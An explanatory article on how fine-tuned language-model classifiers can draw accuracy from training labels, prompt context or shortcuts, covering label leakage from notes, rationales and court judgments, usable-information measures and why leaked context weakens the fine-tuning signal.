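# Testing whether a fine-tuned classifier learned from its labels or from its prompt

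## Where a fine-tuned classifier's accuracy can come from

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To use it as a classifier, people put a text and a question about it into the prompt and accept only a few fixed tokens as answers, one for each class. Companies sort support tickets this way, and AI developers flag dangerous requests. Developers can usually improve such a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting the model's weights until it gives the correct classes for texts whose classes they already know.

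A classifier's prompt may contain more than the text and the question, such as solved examples, a rubric or a colleague's comment on the case. If a fine-tuned classifier scores 95 per cent with such a prompt, it may have learned the task from its training labels, or it may be taking the answer from the prompt. One way to try to tell these apart is to delete the extra text in training, at evaluation or both, and compare the results. Interpreting the comparison requires knowing where the accuracy could have come from.

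### One token and its probability

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, use about the plainest classifier possible. Their prompt gives the criteria, then the transcript to judge, and ends by telling the model to respond with "1" if the transcript matches the criteria and "0" if it does not. The score compares the probabilities of those two tokens:

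score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "0" a probability of 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 on other continuations, such as a line break. The score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.90.

In fine-tuning, the quantity to reduce is the loss, which for one training item is

loss = −log P(correct label | prompt)

With the natural logarithm, a correct label given a probability of 0.72 adds 0.33 to the loss, and one given 0.99 adds 0.01. Martin and Roger leave every other token out of the loss, so a long transcript contributes a single term. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) calls this completion-only fine-tuning. In all-tokens fine-tuning, the model also has to predict the instruction and the input text. Completion-only training is a common choice for classifiers, and *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*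 (2025) uses it in all its experiments. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) prints the usual method, which takes very little code. It sets each prompt token's target to −100, a value that the standard loss function skips.

"Masking the prompt" removes the prompt from the loss but leaves it in the input. The model computes its answer from the whole prompt during both training and use. If a comment under the message reveals the answer, relying on that comment lowers the loss as much as working out the answer from the message would.

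### Solved examples and notes

Few-shot examples are labelled texts placed in the prompt before the item to classify. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples and never updated its weights. Using examples in this way is called in-context learning. A footnote in the paper leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one that it met in pre-training, the earlier and much larger round of training on general text. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also points out that in-context learning need not involve learning anything new.

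Sometimes the examples do supply something the model could not have known. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, labelled pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", showed a dozen of them to models of three to four billion parameters, and traced how the models produced the right label for a new sentence. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) copy the class of each example sentence onto the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with those stored classes and copy the label attached to the matching ones. The model therefore looks the answer up in the prompt, which it could not do without the examples.

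Notes are any other text about the task or the item, such as a rubric, an annotator's comment, or a written reason for the label. The criteria in Martin and Roger's prompts are notes about the task. Notes, instructions, and few-shot examples together make up the prompt context, which is everything in the prompt except the item.

### A classifier for urgent messages

Take a company that rents out card terminals to shops and wants a model to mark incoming customer messages as urgent (1) or not urgent (0). Its staff have labelled several thousand old messages. Each training prompt contains six solved examples and, since the messages come from the company's archive, the note that an employee made when handling the message. One of these prompts reads in full:

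```
You will see messages from customers who rent card terminals.
Give the label 1 if a message is urgent and 0 if it is not.
```

Message: The terminal at our only till has been dead since we opened.
Label: 1

Message: Could you send me a copy of the March invoice?
Label: 0

Message: You have my address wrong AGAIN. Fix this today!
Label: 0

Message: Our terminal refuses every card and there is a queue out
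of the door.
Label: 1

Message: How do I change the language on the receipts?
Label: 0

Message: Good morning, both our terminals have lost their connection.
Kind regards, Ada
Label: 1

Message: No card payment has gone through since eight this morning.
Please call me back immediately.
Employee's note: Rang back at once, engineer on site the same afternoon.
Label:
```

The correct next token is "1". The prompt doesn't define what the company means by "urgent". The staff who set the labels count a message as urgent if the customer cannot take card payments at the time of writing, regardless of the message's tone.

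Hospitals face nearly the same problem. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, had physicians label 280 patient messages from a health system in Illinois and trained several models to identify the urgent ones. Their prompt for this task tells the model to answer yes if a message is "medically urgent", but it doesn't define the term or include an employee's note.

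### Four ways to get the same answer

The model may have learned to do the task in pre-training. It has processed a lot of text in which people with broken equipment want help quickly, and the everyday sense of "urgent" is enough to label a message from a shop that cannot take payments. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats this ability as a classifier, f₀(x), the model's prediction from the instruction and the item x alone. GPT-4o labelled 90 per cent of the hospital messages correctly this way, before any fine-tuning.

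The answer may also come from the prompt context. *Semantic Anchors* writes this second classifier as f_icl(x; S), where S is the set of solved examples. The message about failed payments resembles the example about refused cards, whose label is 1, and a lookup like the one Gao and Gao traced would copy that label. The classifier could get the label from the employee's note even without this lookup, because nobody sends an engineer the same afternoon for a routine question. The note is therefore leakage, since it reveals the label and won't exist when a new message arrives.

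The labels in a prompt can strongly affect a model's answers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small models eight solved examples that all had the same label, then tested them on items of the other class. Accuracy fell to 12 per cent or less in every model, against 51 to 86 per cent with a balanced set of labels. The tasks were not hard, since the Pythia, Llama and Qwen-8B models got 90 to 100 per cent right with no examples. In one Llama model, the correct answer was present in the middle layers before the upper layers overrode it. These models had no instruction training, and a prompt with eight identical labels is an extreme case. Prompt labels do not always matter this much. Liu reports that *random* labels in the examples barely hurt accuracy in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). Solved examples can therefore raise accuracy without showing the model which texts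 belong with which label, or they can determine its answer.

The third source, and the one the company is paying for, is a rule learned from the labels. After several thousand messages, the weights may have changed so that the model detects when a customer cannot take payments and answers 1 for that reason. Such a rule can become strong enough to override the prompt. Martin and Roger found fine-tuned models that kept applying the classification they had been trained on even when the prompt specified a different one.

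A classifier can also get its accuracy from individual words in the message. If "immediately" appears mostly in urgent messages, a model can do well by detecting that word and ignoring the rest. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but does not define the task, is a shortcut. Because it is in the message itself, cleaning up the rest of the prompt does not remove it. Shifa and colleagues deliberately kept "please" and "thanks" in the hospital messages because urgent requests tended to be blunter than administrative ones. These words help predict urgency, but a patient with chest pain may also say "please". A simple classifier that weighs only how often words occur got 76 per cent of their urgency labels right.

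For the message about failed payments, each of these sources gives "1", possibly with the same probability. They can also contribute jointly to a single answer. Accuracy measures how often the token was correct, and the four sources will usually give the same answer on an ordinary day's messages.

Comparing accuracy across set-ups is of limited help in finding where a classifier's accuracy comes from. In *TickIt*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a system that ByteDance's cloud business uses to decide which customer tickets to escalate to specialists. They ran it with and without fine-tuning, and with and without solved examples. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of escalations that were justified with the share of serious tickets caught. The prompt alone scored 0.819, the prompt with solved examples 0.849, the fine-tuned model 0.862, and the fine-tuned model with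 solved examples 0.850. (The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so this is not single-token classification.) Solved examples did not improve the fine-tuned model, and the developers suspect that fine-tuning had already covered the same or similar tickets. That is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The test set had only 160 tickets, all of which the system had already escalated and staff had then judged. Staff approved about 81 per cent of these decisions overall. If that share held in the test set, a program that escalated every ticket would score about 0.90, higher than all four set-ups.

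*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared the same ingredients on 23 difficult benchmark tasks and found wider gaps. With about 150 labelled items for most tasks, a nine-billion-parameter model averaged 56.6 per cent from solved examples alone, 69.7 per cent from fine-tuning alone and 78.7 per cent from fine-tuning on prompts that contained solved examples. In the combined version, the loss covers the examples' labels as well as the final label. Both ingredients clearly contribute here. But the model that scored 78.7 per cent also had solved examples in its prompt during testing, so the figure does not measure how much of the task it had learned in its weights.

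### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If someone deletes the six examples from the terminal company's prompt and accuracy does not change, they may report that the model does not need the examples, that it learned from the labels, or that it learned the task. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

A model that *does not need the examples* did not necessarily learn the task in training. GPT-4o got 90 per cent on the hospital messages without any fine-tuning, and a broken classifier that always answers 0 does not need examples either. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) measures what a model has learned in its weights partly by how closely its outputs with randomly chosen examples match its outputs with none. This measure has the same limitation. It is informative when it rises during training, as it does in several of the paper's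 runs on translation and on writing database queries, but a single high value at the end could equally come from a model that had ignored the examples from the start.

If a model *learned from the labels*, the same training with different labels would have produced a different classifier. Testing this requires at least a baseline, which is the accuracy of the same model with the same prompt before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the hospital's GPT-4o from 90 to 97.5 per cent, or 21 more correct messages out of 280. Even a real gain may not come from learning to judge urgency. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* scores every text twice, with the answer letters swapped the second time, because a model without fine-tuning may prefer one letter to another. If fine-tuning only corrects such a preference, the model has learned something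 from the labels, but nothing about urgency. A model can also learn from its labels and still need the examples in its prompt, if every prompt it trained on included them.

The strongest of the three claims is that the model *learned the task*, because it concerns the rule the model applies. For example, the company labels the message "This is the third wrong invoice. Correct it immediately!" as 0 because the customer can still take payments. A model that relies on the word "immediately" outputs 1. This model doesn't need the examples, but it learned the wrong rule from the labels.

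Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested whether models that label cases correctly can also state the rule behind the labels. They invented 48 rules over a handful of attributes (for instance, that two particular attributes must both be high) and showed four large models 100 or 200 labelled cases in the prompt, checking that the cases were enough to determine the rule. When the models labelled new cases directly, they were right 67 to 83 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked the models to state the rule and then applied that rule to the same cases, accuracy dropped to between 50 and 63 per cent, where 50 is chance. The models named nearly every attribute as relevant and never picked out exactly the right set. They may still have used the right rule when labelling, because a model might be able to apply a rule that it cannot put into words. But a respectable accuracy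 cannot be taken as a sign that a model can state the rule.

The reverse also happened when the same researchers fine-tuned a smaller model only to state rules. It stated 96 per cent of new rules correctly, but its accuracy at labelling cases fell from 64 per cent to chance. Training on both tasks at once brought accuracy to 98 per cent for labelling and 97 per cent for stating rules.

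## Helpful context and leaked answers

The six solved examples and the employee's note in the terminal company's prompt both make a right answer more likely. Because of where the information came from, the note ("engineer on site the same afternoon") is leakage, while the examples are, with some exceptions, legitimate help.

Kaufman and colleagues' *Leakage in data mining* (2012) gives the standard definition of leakage as information about the target (here, the label) that should not be legitimately available to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe it as a relationship between inputs and target that exists only because of how someone collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship is missing from the real cases, so the test score is too high. They collected reports of such errors from 17 scientific fields,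 affecting 329 papers. They also checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars, four of which reported that complex models beat an old statistical method. All four had leakage, and the advantage almost disappeared when the errors were corrected.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. They decline to subdivide one type, the use of illegitimate inputs, because judging legitimacy takes knowledge of the particular problem. Their example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. This input is illegitimate because new patients would not have the prescription yet, and those who have it do not need the prediction.

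Text in a classifier's prompt is legitimate, however much it raises accuracy, if its information would exist when the classifier is used in practice and whoever produced it did not know the label. Text that fails either condition and reveals something about the label is leakage.

Information from after the moment of prediction is easy to include by mistake. *OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when a lung cancer becomes resistant to a drug, reports that two of its inputs drew on samples taken after that moment, close to the time when the disease progressed. With those inputs the AUC was 0.92, and without them it fell to chance. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The leak had also hidden a problem with the label. Nearly every patient in the group progressed eventually, so the label hardly varied, and the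 developers had to redefine it before any model could learn to predict it.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that correct dates are not enough to rule out leaked answers in hospital models. A doctor may order a blood culture well before anyone diagnoses sepsis, but she orders it because she already suspects an infection. The paper cites an early sepsis model from Epic, which makes software for hospital records. The model's AUC was 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning were excluded. An updated version's AUC fell by only about 0.02 under a similar restriction. Such restrictions also change which patients remain in the test, so the gaps do not measure exactly how much of either model's performance came from the doctors'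 judgment.

Yang and colleagues use "leakage" only for errors of timing and treat this as a separate problem. That makes sense for sepsis, where a doctor's suspicion is distinct from the patient's condition. But the label "urgent" is itself a judgement by the company's staff. If an employee acts on that judgement and writes down the action, the note contains the label in other words.

### From a rubric to a note about the duty manager

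A rubric such as "a message is urgent if the customer cannot take card payments at the time of writing" meets both conditions, because the company has it before the next message arrives and nobody needed that message's label to write it. It would not meet them if someone had added a line for each test message that the model got wrong.

Fixed examples are legitimate for the same reason. If every prompt contains the same six examples, they cannot reveal the label of any one message, because the same text precedes messages labelled 1 and messages labelled 0. A person who saw only the examples would have to give the same answer every time, and would be right half the time if the labels were balanced. But the examples can define the task. In the company's prompt, the angry message about a wrong address is labelled 0 and Ada's polite message about two dead terminals is labelled 1, which is evidence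 that tone is not the criterion.

Examples often help in a more basic way, by showing what kind of text to expect and which labels are possible. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, models kept up to 95 per cent of the gain from examples when the prompt contained only the example texts or only the set of labels, as long as the format was right. The rule about fixed examples has one exception. If one of the six examples is also a training or test item, its prompt contains its own label, so the company has to remove those six messages from both sets.

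Many systems search an archive for texts similar to each item and use them as its examples. The context then varies with the item and can carry information about its label, since a message about a dead terminal brings up other messages about dead terminals, most of them labelled 1. This is legitimate if the search covers only messages that staff had labelled before the new one arrived. A search through the whole archive can return the same customer's next message ("Still no payments, this is my second email"), which would not yet exist when the classifier had to label the first one.

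Even legitimate retrieval can teach a model to copy labels from its prompt. Malu and colleagues tested for copying by shuffling the examples in the prompt and checking whether the model repeated a label from an example that had little to do with the item. Models fine-tuned with similar examples copied more. Copying declined during training in models given random examples or examples chosen for contrast. They describe this as a stress test, so it does not measure how often a model would copy in ordinary use.

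A near-duplicate of the item is the extreme case. *Z-ICL* (2022) placed an exact copy of the test item among the examples, labelled either correctly or incorrectly, and the models usually repeated that label. Whether such a copy is leakage depends on why it is in the archive. Customers do send the same complaint twice, and if staff have already labelled the first copy, looking it up is a sensible way to label the second. But if the copy exists because the company exported the same email from two mailboxes, new messages will not have such a copy, and the test score will be too high.

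Now suppose the employee's note reads "Sent to duty manager". It fails both conditions, because a new message arrives without a note and the employee wrote this one after deciding that the message could not wait. The note leaks the answer even without the word "urgent". *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem in hospital notes. Staff mention a patient's discharge plans in progress notes before the formal discharge, and the usual precautions, such as filtering by date or deleting explicit discharge terms, can miss these indirect signs.

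The company could wait to run its classifier until an employee has read the message and written the note. The note would then be available, but the classifier would mostly be repeating the employee's decision. By contrast, a note from the customer's file, such as "one terminal, no spare", is legitimate and useful. Both kinds may be stored in the same field of the company's database, so someone has to check what employees wrote there and when.

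### What the message adds to the note

Context can leave the item itself with little to add, and usable information can measure how much it adds. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced this quantity, which counts only the information that a given family of models can extract. Mutual information, the classical measure, ignores how much computation extraction takes, so an encrypted message can contain as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text. The two measures are equal when the family of models has no restrictions.

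Let X be the item, Y the label and C the context. H(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any model in the family reaches when it predicts the label from the item. The loss is the one used in fine-tuning, but with logarithms to base 2, which gives the result in bits. For two equally common labels, a model with nothing to read can do no better than give each a probability of one half, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The item alone is worth

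I(X→Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended this to measure what one input adds to another:

I(X→Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,X)

To estimate how much the item adds to the context in predicting the label, researchers train two models of the same kind, one on the context with a placeholder for the item and the other on the context and the item together. The estimate is the difference between their losses on new items. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best model in a family, and a badly trained model can make the estimate too high or too low. Hewitt and colleagues used the method to study what the layers of language models encode about grammar, but the formula works for any pair of inputs.

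Suppose the terminal company trains a model on each combination of inputs and gets these losses (the figures are invented):

| The model reads | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Neither message nor note | 1.00 |
| The note | 0.25 |
| The message | 0.45 |
| The message and the note | 0.20 |

The message provides 1.00 − 0.45 = 0.55 bits on its own, but adds only 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 bits when the note is present. The other 0.50 bits are still in the message, but the note already supplies them. When a new message arrives without a note, the company needs all 0.55 bits from the message, and a model trained with notes may never have learned to extract them.

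Comparing the separate scores would be misleading here. The note alone is worth 0.75 bits, so subtracting its value from the message's gives −0.20, as if the message added nothing. Hewitt and colleagues proposed the conditional version to avoid this mistake, since an input can be weaker overall than another and still contain information the other lacks.

Unlike the note, fixed examples are the same for every message, so H(Y|C) stays at 1 bit and the examples alone give no information about the label. But if they help a limited model understand the task, they lower H(Y|C,X), and the message then provides more than 0.55 bits. A low value of I(X→Y|C) does not prove leakage, because well-chosen retrieved examples can also predict most of the label, and the formula does not account for when the context was written.

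What counts as too low is partly a matter of choice. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns these measures into pass-or-fail tests for datasets, with a default tolerance of 0.01 bits. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the whole tweet provided 0.649 bits of information about the label, and a list of the offensive words in it provided 0.563. The rest of the tweet therefore added 0.086 bits, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01 but not at 0.1. The company's 0.05 bits would also pass at 0.01 and fail at 0.1.

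### Reasons written for a known label

Some datasets include a written explanation for each label, which can give the label away if it is put in the prompt as guidance. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how often such explanations do this. They trained a language model, T5, to predict an answer from the item, the explanation or both, and counted an explanation as leaking if the model got the answer right from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85 per cent of human-written explanations leaked in CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, and about 97 per cent in e-SNLI, where the task is to say how one sentence relates to another.

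With three possible answers, random guessing would count as a leak about a third of the time, far below either figure. The observer model also missed some leaks. When the researchers did the observer model's task themselves on 600 cases, they could get the answer from the explanation alone in 428, and the model had classed 87 of those as not leaking.

Their main aim was to find out whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will answer, beyond simply stating it. For each item, they took the observer's result with the explanation (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and subtracted the result without it. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages these differences separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then gives the two groups equal weight:

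LAS = ½ (average gain, leaking + average gain, non-leaking)

Human explanations scored 14.7 percentage points on the common-sense questions and 4.3 on the sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues do not consider an explanation bad because it leaks the answer, since good reasons tend to point to their conclusion. That is fair for a human reader, but in a classifier's prompt the same explanation is leakage, because nobody can write the reason for a label before deciding on the label.

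LAS fails if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty. *REV* (2022) instead measured what an explanation adds to a vacuous sentence that merely combines the question with its answer. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this sentence can itself reveal the label, leaving the explanation nothing to add. Their method trains a small model on the explanations alone to find the words that reveal the answer. It then generates versions of the explanations in which those words fit other labels, and trains the final evaluator to ignore whatever changes between versions.

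Jiang and colleagues tested their measure on yes-or-no questions paired with relevant facts that people had collected. The facts scored 0.115, the facts followed by a sentence stating the answer scored 0.119, and that sentence alone scored 0.038. An older measure, which is based on the gain in accuracy and does not account for leakage, gave 0.138 for the facts and 0.406 for the answer sentence, with or without the facts. They also found that deleting the revealing words, though easier, does not work well for free text, where leaked and useful information are hard to separate.

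Searching for telltale phrases is an even weaker check. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports searching 10,000 machine-written reasons for wording such as "supports the given label", finding about 50 that argued backward from the label, and having people correct them. The true number may be higher, since a reason can argue backward without using any of those phrases. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a more direct check, which keeps the question but swaps the answer shown to the model, generates the reasoning again and measures how much it changes.

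Checking that a reason is correct does not show how it was produced. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that this can matter when a model is trained to write the reasoning itself. They had an eight-billion-parameter model solve the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the answer in view, kept only the correct solutions, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. On a standard mathematics test, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1 per cent, and the other scored 78.9 per cent. Most of the loss came from asking the model to argue toward the answer. When the answer was visible but the instruction was neutral, the score fell by only about one point. Scores on multiple-choice tests did not fall, so the result does not predict similar damage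 to a classifier that outputs a single token.

Written reasons can be legitimate if they do not depend on the true label. In one design Hase and colleagues tested, a model writes an explanation for every possible answer and a classifier then compares them. The terminal company could do the same by attaching an argument for 1 and an argument for 0 to each message. New messages would also have both arguments, so the presence of either would reveal nothing about the true label.

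### Outcomes in tribunal judgments

Court judgments leak answers in the same way as the employee's note. Researchers who want to predict how a case will end can rarely get the documents that the parties filed beforehand, so they use the published judgment, which a judge wrote after deciding the case. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reports that case descriptions in two widely used benchmarks name the statute that the model is supposed to predict. The paper's remedy was to mask every number in the text, which hides section numbers along with dates and sums of money.

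Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues studied less obvious cues in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026). They took 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers, and trained models to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence. Each model's input was a description of the claim, usually a few words long, and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 tokens. The summaries came from the project behind *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), which had deliberately left out explicit statements of the outcome.

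A language model extracted the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims from the judgments, and a legal expert extracted those of the 1,128 test claims by reading the full text. Two annotators trained in employment law also looked for signs of the outcome in the summaries and claim descriptions, and at least one of them found some in 289 test claims (26 per cent). That is probably an underestimate, because they were told to mark outcomes that the text stated explicitly. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on the marked claims than on the others. The exception counted single words, so it could not detect a phrase such as "judgment for claimant".

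The main experiments used a simple classifier that weighs the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. To find the leaking ones, Watson and colleagues had a DeepSeek language model sort all 5,000 into explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage. DeepSeek saw neither the true outcomes nor the weights that the classifier gave the phrases. It marked 200 phrases, or 4 per cent, as leaking. They then ran the classifier in four ways and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes:

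| Training text | Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 phrases | Only the 200 phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases | The 200 phrases masked | 60.85 |
| The 200 phrases masked | The 200 phrases masked | 61.62 |

Legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 51, which is lower than the score of a model with only the 200 phrases. Yet masking those phrases at test time lowered the original model's score by only 1.42 points. This matches the pattern in the terminal company's figures, since the phrases are very useful alone but add little to the remaining text.

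Watson and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that the model relied on leaked wording when making predictions, but this evidence is weak. With 1,128 claims, the standard error of an accuracy near 62 per cent is about 1.4 points, although testing both versions on the same claims makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Part of the fall may also have occurred because the masked summaries were unlike anything in the training data.

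The list of phrases is also uncertain. A law professor and a doctoral student each checked a sample of 30. They agreed with each other on 73 per cent, while DeepSeek agreed with the student on 67 per cent and with the professor on 53 per cent. The listed phrase "unauthorised deduction from" strongly predicted a win, but a worker claiming unpaid wages could well have used those words before any hearing. If such phrases are common on the list, the 56.07 figure overstates the performance possible from leakage alone.

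The retrained model scored 61.62, so a classifier can do nearly as well without these 200 phrases. Watson and colleagues conclude that it found genuine legal signals in the rest of the text. Some of those signals may be leakage that DeepSeek missed, because every summary is still based on a judgment, and the judgment's writer chose which facts to mention after deciding who had won. Documents written before the decision would be a better test. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights that used such documents and got lower scores, but note that these documents may also lack facts that mattered to the result.

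## Why a label teaches less when the prompt already predicts it

Leaked context makes a test score too high, but it can also do harm during fine-tuning. A label changes the weights in proportion to the model's error on that item. If the employee's note already leads the model to the right answer, the error is small and the label changes little, however much the model could have learned from the message.

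### The error signal from one label

Assume that the model gives all its probability to the two answer tokens. Before it computes probabilities it computes a raw score for each token, and only the difference between the two scores matters. Call this difference z, and let p be the probability of "1":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is −log p if the label y is 1, and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. A small increase in z raises p at the rate p(1 − p). For a label of 1, the loss therefore changes at the rate −(1/p) × p(1 − p), which is p − 1. For a label of 0, the same steps give p. One formula covers both cases:

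d(loss)/dz = p − y

Training moves z against this slope, so the size of p − y is the strength of the error signal. In a made-up example, suppose the label is 1 and the model gives the message about failed payments a 0.98 probability of being urgent when it can read the note, and 0.60 when it cannot.

| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right label | 0.98 | 0.60 |
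| Loss | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Size of the error signal | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Probability after one step | 0.9804 | 0.69 |

The signal is twenty times larger without the note. The last row assumes a step that moves z by exactly the size of the signal.

For any single weight w in the model, the chain rule gives

change in w = −(learning rate) × (p − y) × dz/dw

The last factor, dz/dw, is how strongly the score depends on that weight for this prompt. The twentyfold difference carries over to the weights only if dz/dw is about as large with the note as without it.

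If the model can easily learn to use the note, the error shrinks before the model has learned much from the message, even if the note did not predict the label before training. For example, a very simple model might compute its score as z = aN + bM, where N stands for the note and M for the message. Both inputs always point to the right label, but the note is the clearer signal, so N is 3 or −3 and M is 1 or −1. The weights a and b start at zero. Each training step changes a three times as much as b, and N is also three times as large as M, so the note's contribution to the score grows nine times as fast as the message's.

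When z reaches 4, this model gives the right label a probability of 0.98. The note supplies 3.6 of the 4 and the message supplies 0.4. Without the note, z is 0.4 and the probability is 0.60. If the company had trained the same model on messages alone, the message would have had to supply all 4. Further training with the note is nearly useless, because the message's share would reach 4 only when the total reached 40, and the error signal becomes negligible long before that.

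A probability of 0.60 still gives the right answer, so removing the note would not lower accuracy in this example. But real messages contain other cues that push the score in the wrong direction, and these can outweigh a contribution of 0.4 much more easily than one of 4. The harm may therefore appear in the probabilities, or on difficult messages, before it appears in overall accuracy.

### Optimisers and misleading notes

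The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, where a gradient one twentieth the size produces a step one twentieth the size. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Both divide each weight's recent average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so if every gradient shrank by a factor of twenty, the steps would hardly change.

Adam's rescaling weakens the argument but does not refute it. In the two-input model, Adam's early steps change both weights by about the same amount, so each weight is about 1 when z reaches 4. The message then contributes 1 instead of 0.4. On its own, it gives the right label a probability of 0.73, up from 0.60 but still far below the 0.98 reached with the prompt included. The rescaling also does not change the balance between items in the same batch. Other things being equal, an item with an error signal of 0.40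 still counts twenty times as much as one with 0.02.

Another objection is that no note is right every time, and the model still learns from the items where it fails. Suppose the note gives the right label a probability of 0.98 for 95 per cent of messages and only 0.10 for the rest, perhaps because an employee with a quiet afternoon rang back at once about an invoice. The average error signal is

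0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.064

The misleading notes account for 70 per cent of this. The model still learns something from the labels, but mostly from one message in twenty, and those messages are not typical. In some of them, the employee may have been right and the labeller wrong, in which case those errors give the model its strongest training signal.

The most serious objection is that context also affects the other factor in the formula, dz/dw. Context therefore changes the direction of the update as well as its size, so a smaller error can teach the model more than a larger one if it adjusts the right weights and the larger one does not.

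### Learning to translate with the rules in view

*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) tests whether helpful text in the prompt can speed up learning even though the loss is not computed on that text, a setup the paper calls context-enhanced learning. A classifier trained with notes in its prompt and a loss computed only on the label fits this definition.

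The task is a five-step translation between invented alphabets of eight or ten characters each. In each step, every character moves one place to the left (the first goes to the end), and a phrasebook then replaces each pair of characters with a pair from the next alphabet. A phrasebook for eight-character alphabets has 64 rules. After five steps, every output character depends on ten input characters, which have more than a billion possible combinations. Someone with the phrasebooks can translate mechanically, but someone who sees only inputs and outputs has very little information to work from.

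The model was Llama 3.2 3B, a small instruction-trained model from Meta. Its earlier training had not included such phrasebooks, so Zhu and colleagues first taught it to use them. They trained it on 300,000 random sets of phrasebooks for the eight-character version and a million for the ten-character version, with one example per set so that it could not memorise any of them. They also trained it to translate without writing out the intermediate steps. After this training, the model could translate correctly with any set of phrasebooks in its prompt.

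They then fixed one new set of phrasebooks and trained the prepared model to translate with it, using between 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples and going through them once. Only the prompts differed between the five conditions:

| Condition | Rules in the training prompt |
|---|---|
| No context | None |
| Fixed dropout | The rules each string needs, with a random 20 per cent left out |
| Annealed dropout | The needed rules and some unneeded ones, with the share left out rising from 0 to 100 per cent over the first 60 per cent of training and staying there |
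| No dropout | All the rules each string needs, every time |
| Wrong context | As in annealed dropout, but with incorrect rules |

The test used new strings, and the prompt contained no rules. The model learned fastest with annealed dropout, followed by fixed dropout, and training with dropout needed about a tenth as many examples as training with no context. The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart. According to the caption, several of the comparison conditions overlap around random guessing, which is one in eight or one in ten for a single character.

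The model that always had the rules in its prompt learned nothing it could use without them, as the error-signal argument predicts. After the preparation, it could already translate with any phrasebooks it was shown, so its error was close to zero from the first example and there was nothing to correct in the weights. Zhu and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales the gradients, but the model still did not learn to work without the rules.

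The results with wrong rules show that the size of the error signal alone does not determine how much a model learns about the task. A model that relies on its prompt makes larger errors when the rules are wrong than when they are correct, but it mainly learns from those errors to disregard the prompt. The wrong rules followed the same schedule as the correct ones, with no rules in the final 40 per cent of training, so neither the mere presence of the text nor its gradual removal can explain the faster learning with correct rules.

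The fixed dropout result is perhaps the most surprising. Each training string had 20 to 40 characters, so a translation took between 50 and 100 look-ups, and the prompt contained about four fifths of the rules required. At test time the prompt contained none of them. This had almost never happened during training, yet with enough training the model's answers were still perfect. It must have learned the rules separately and then combined them.

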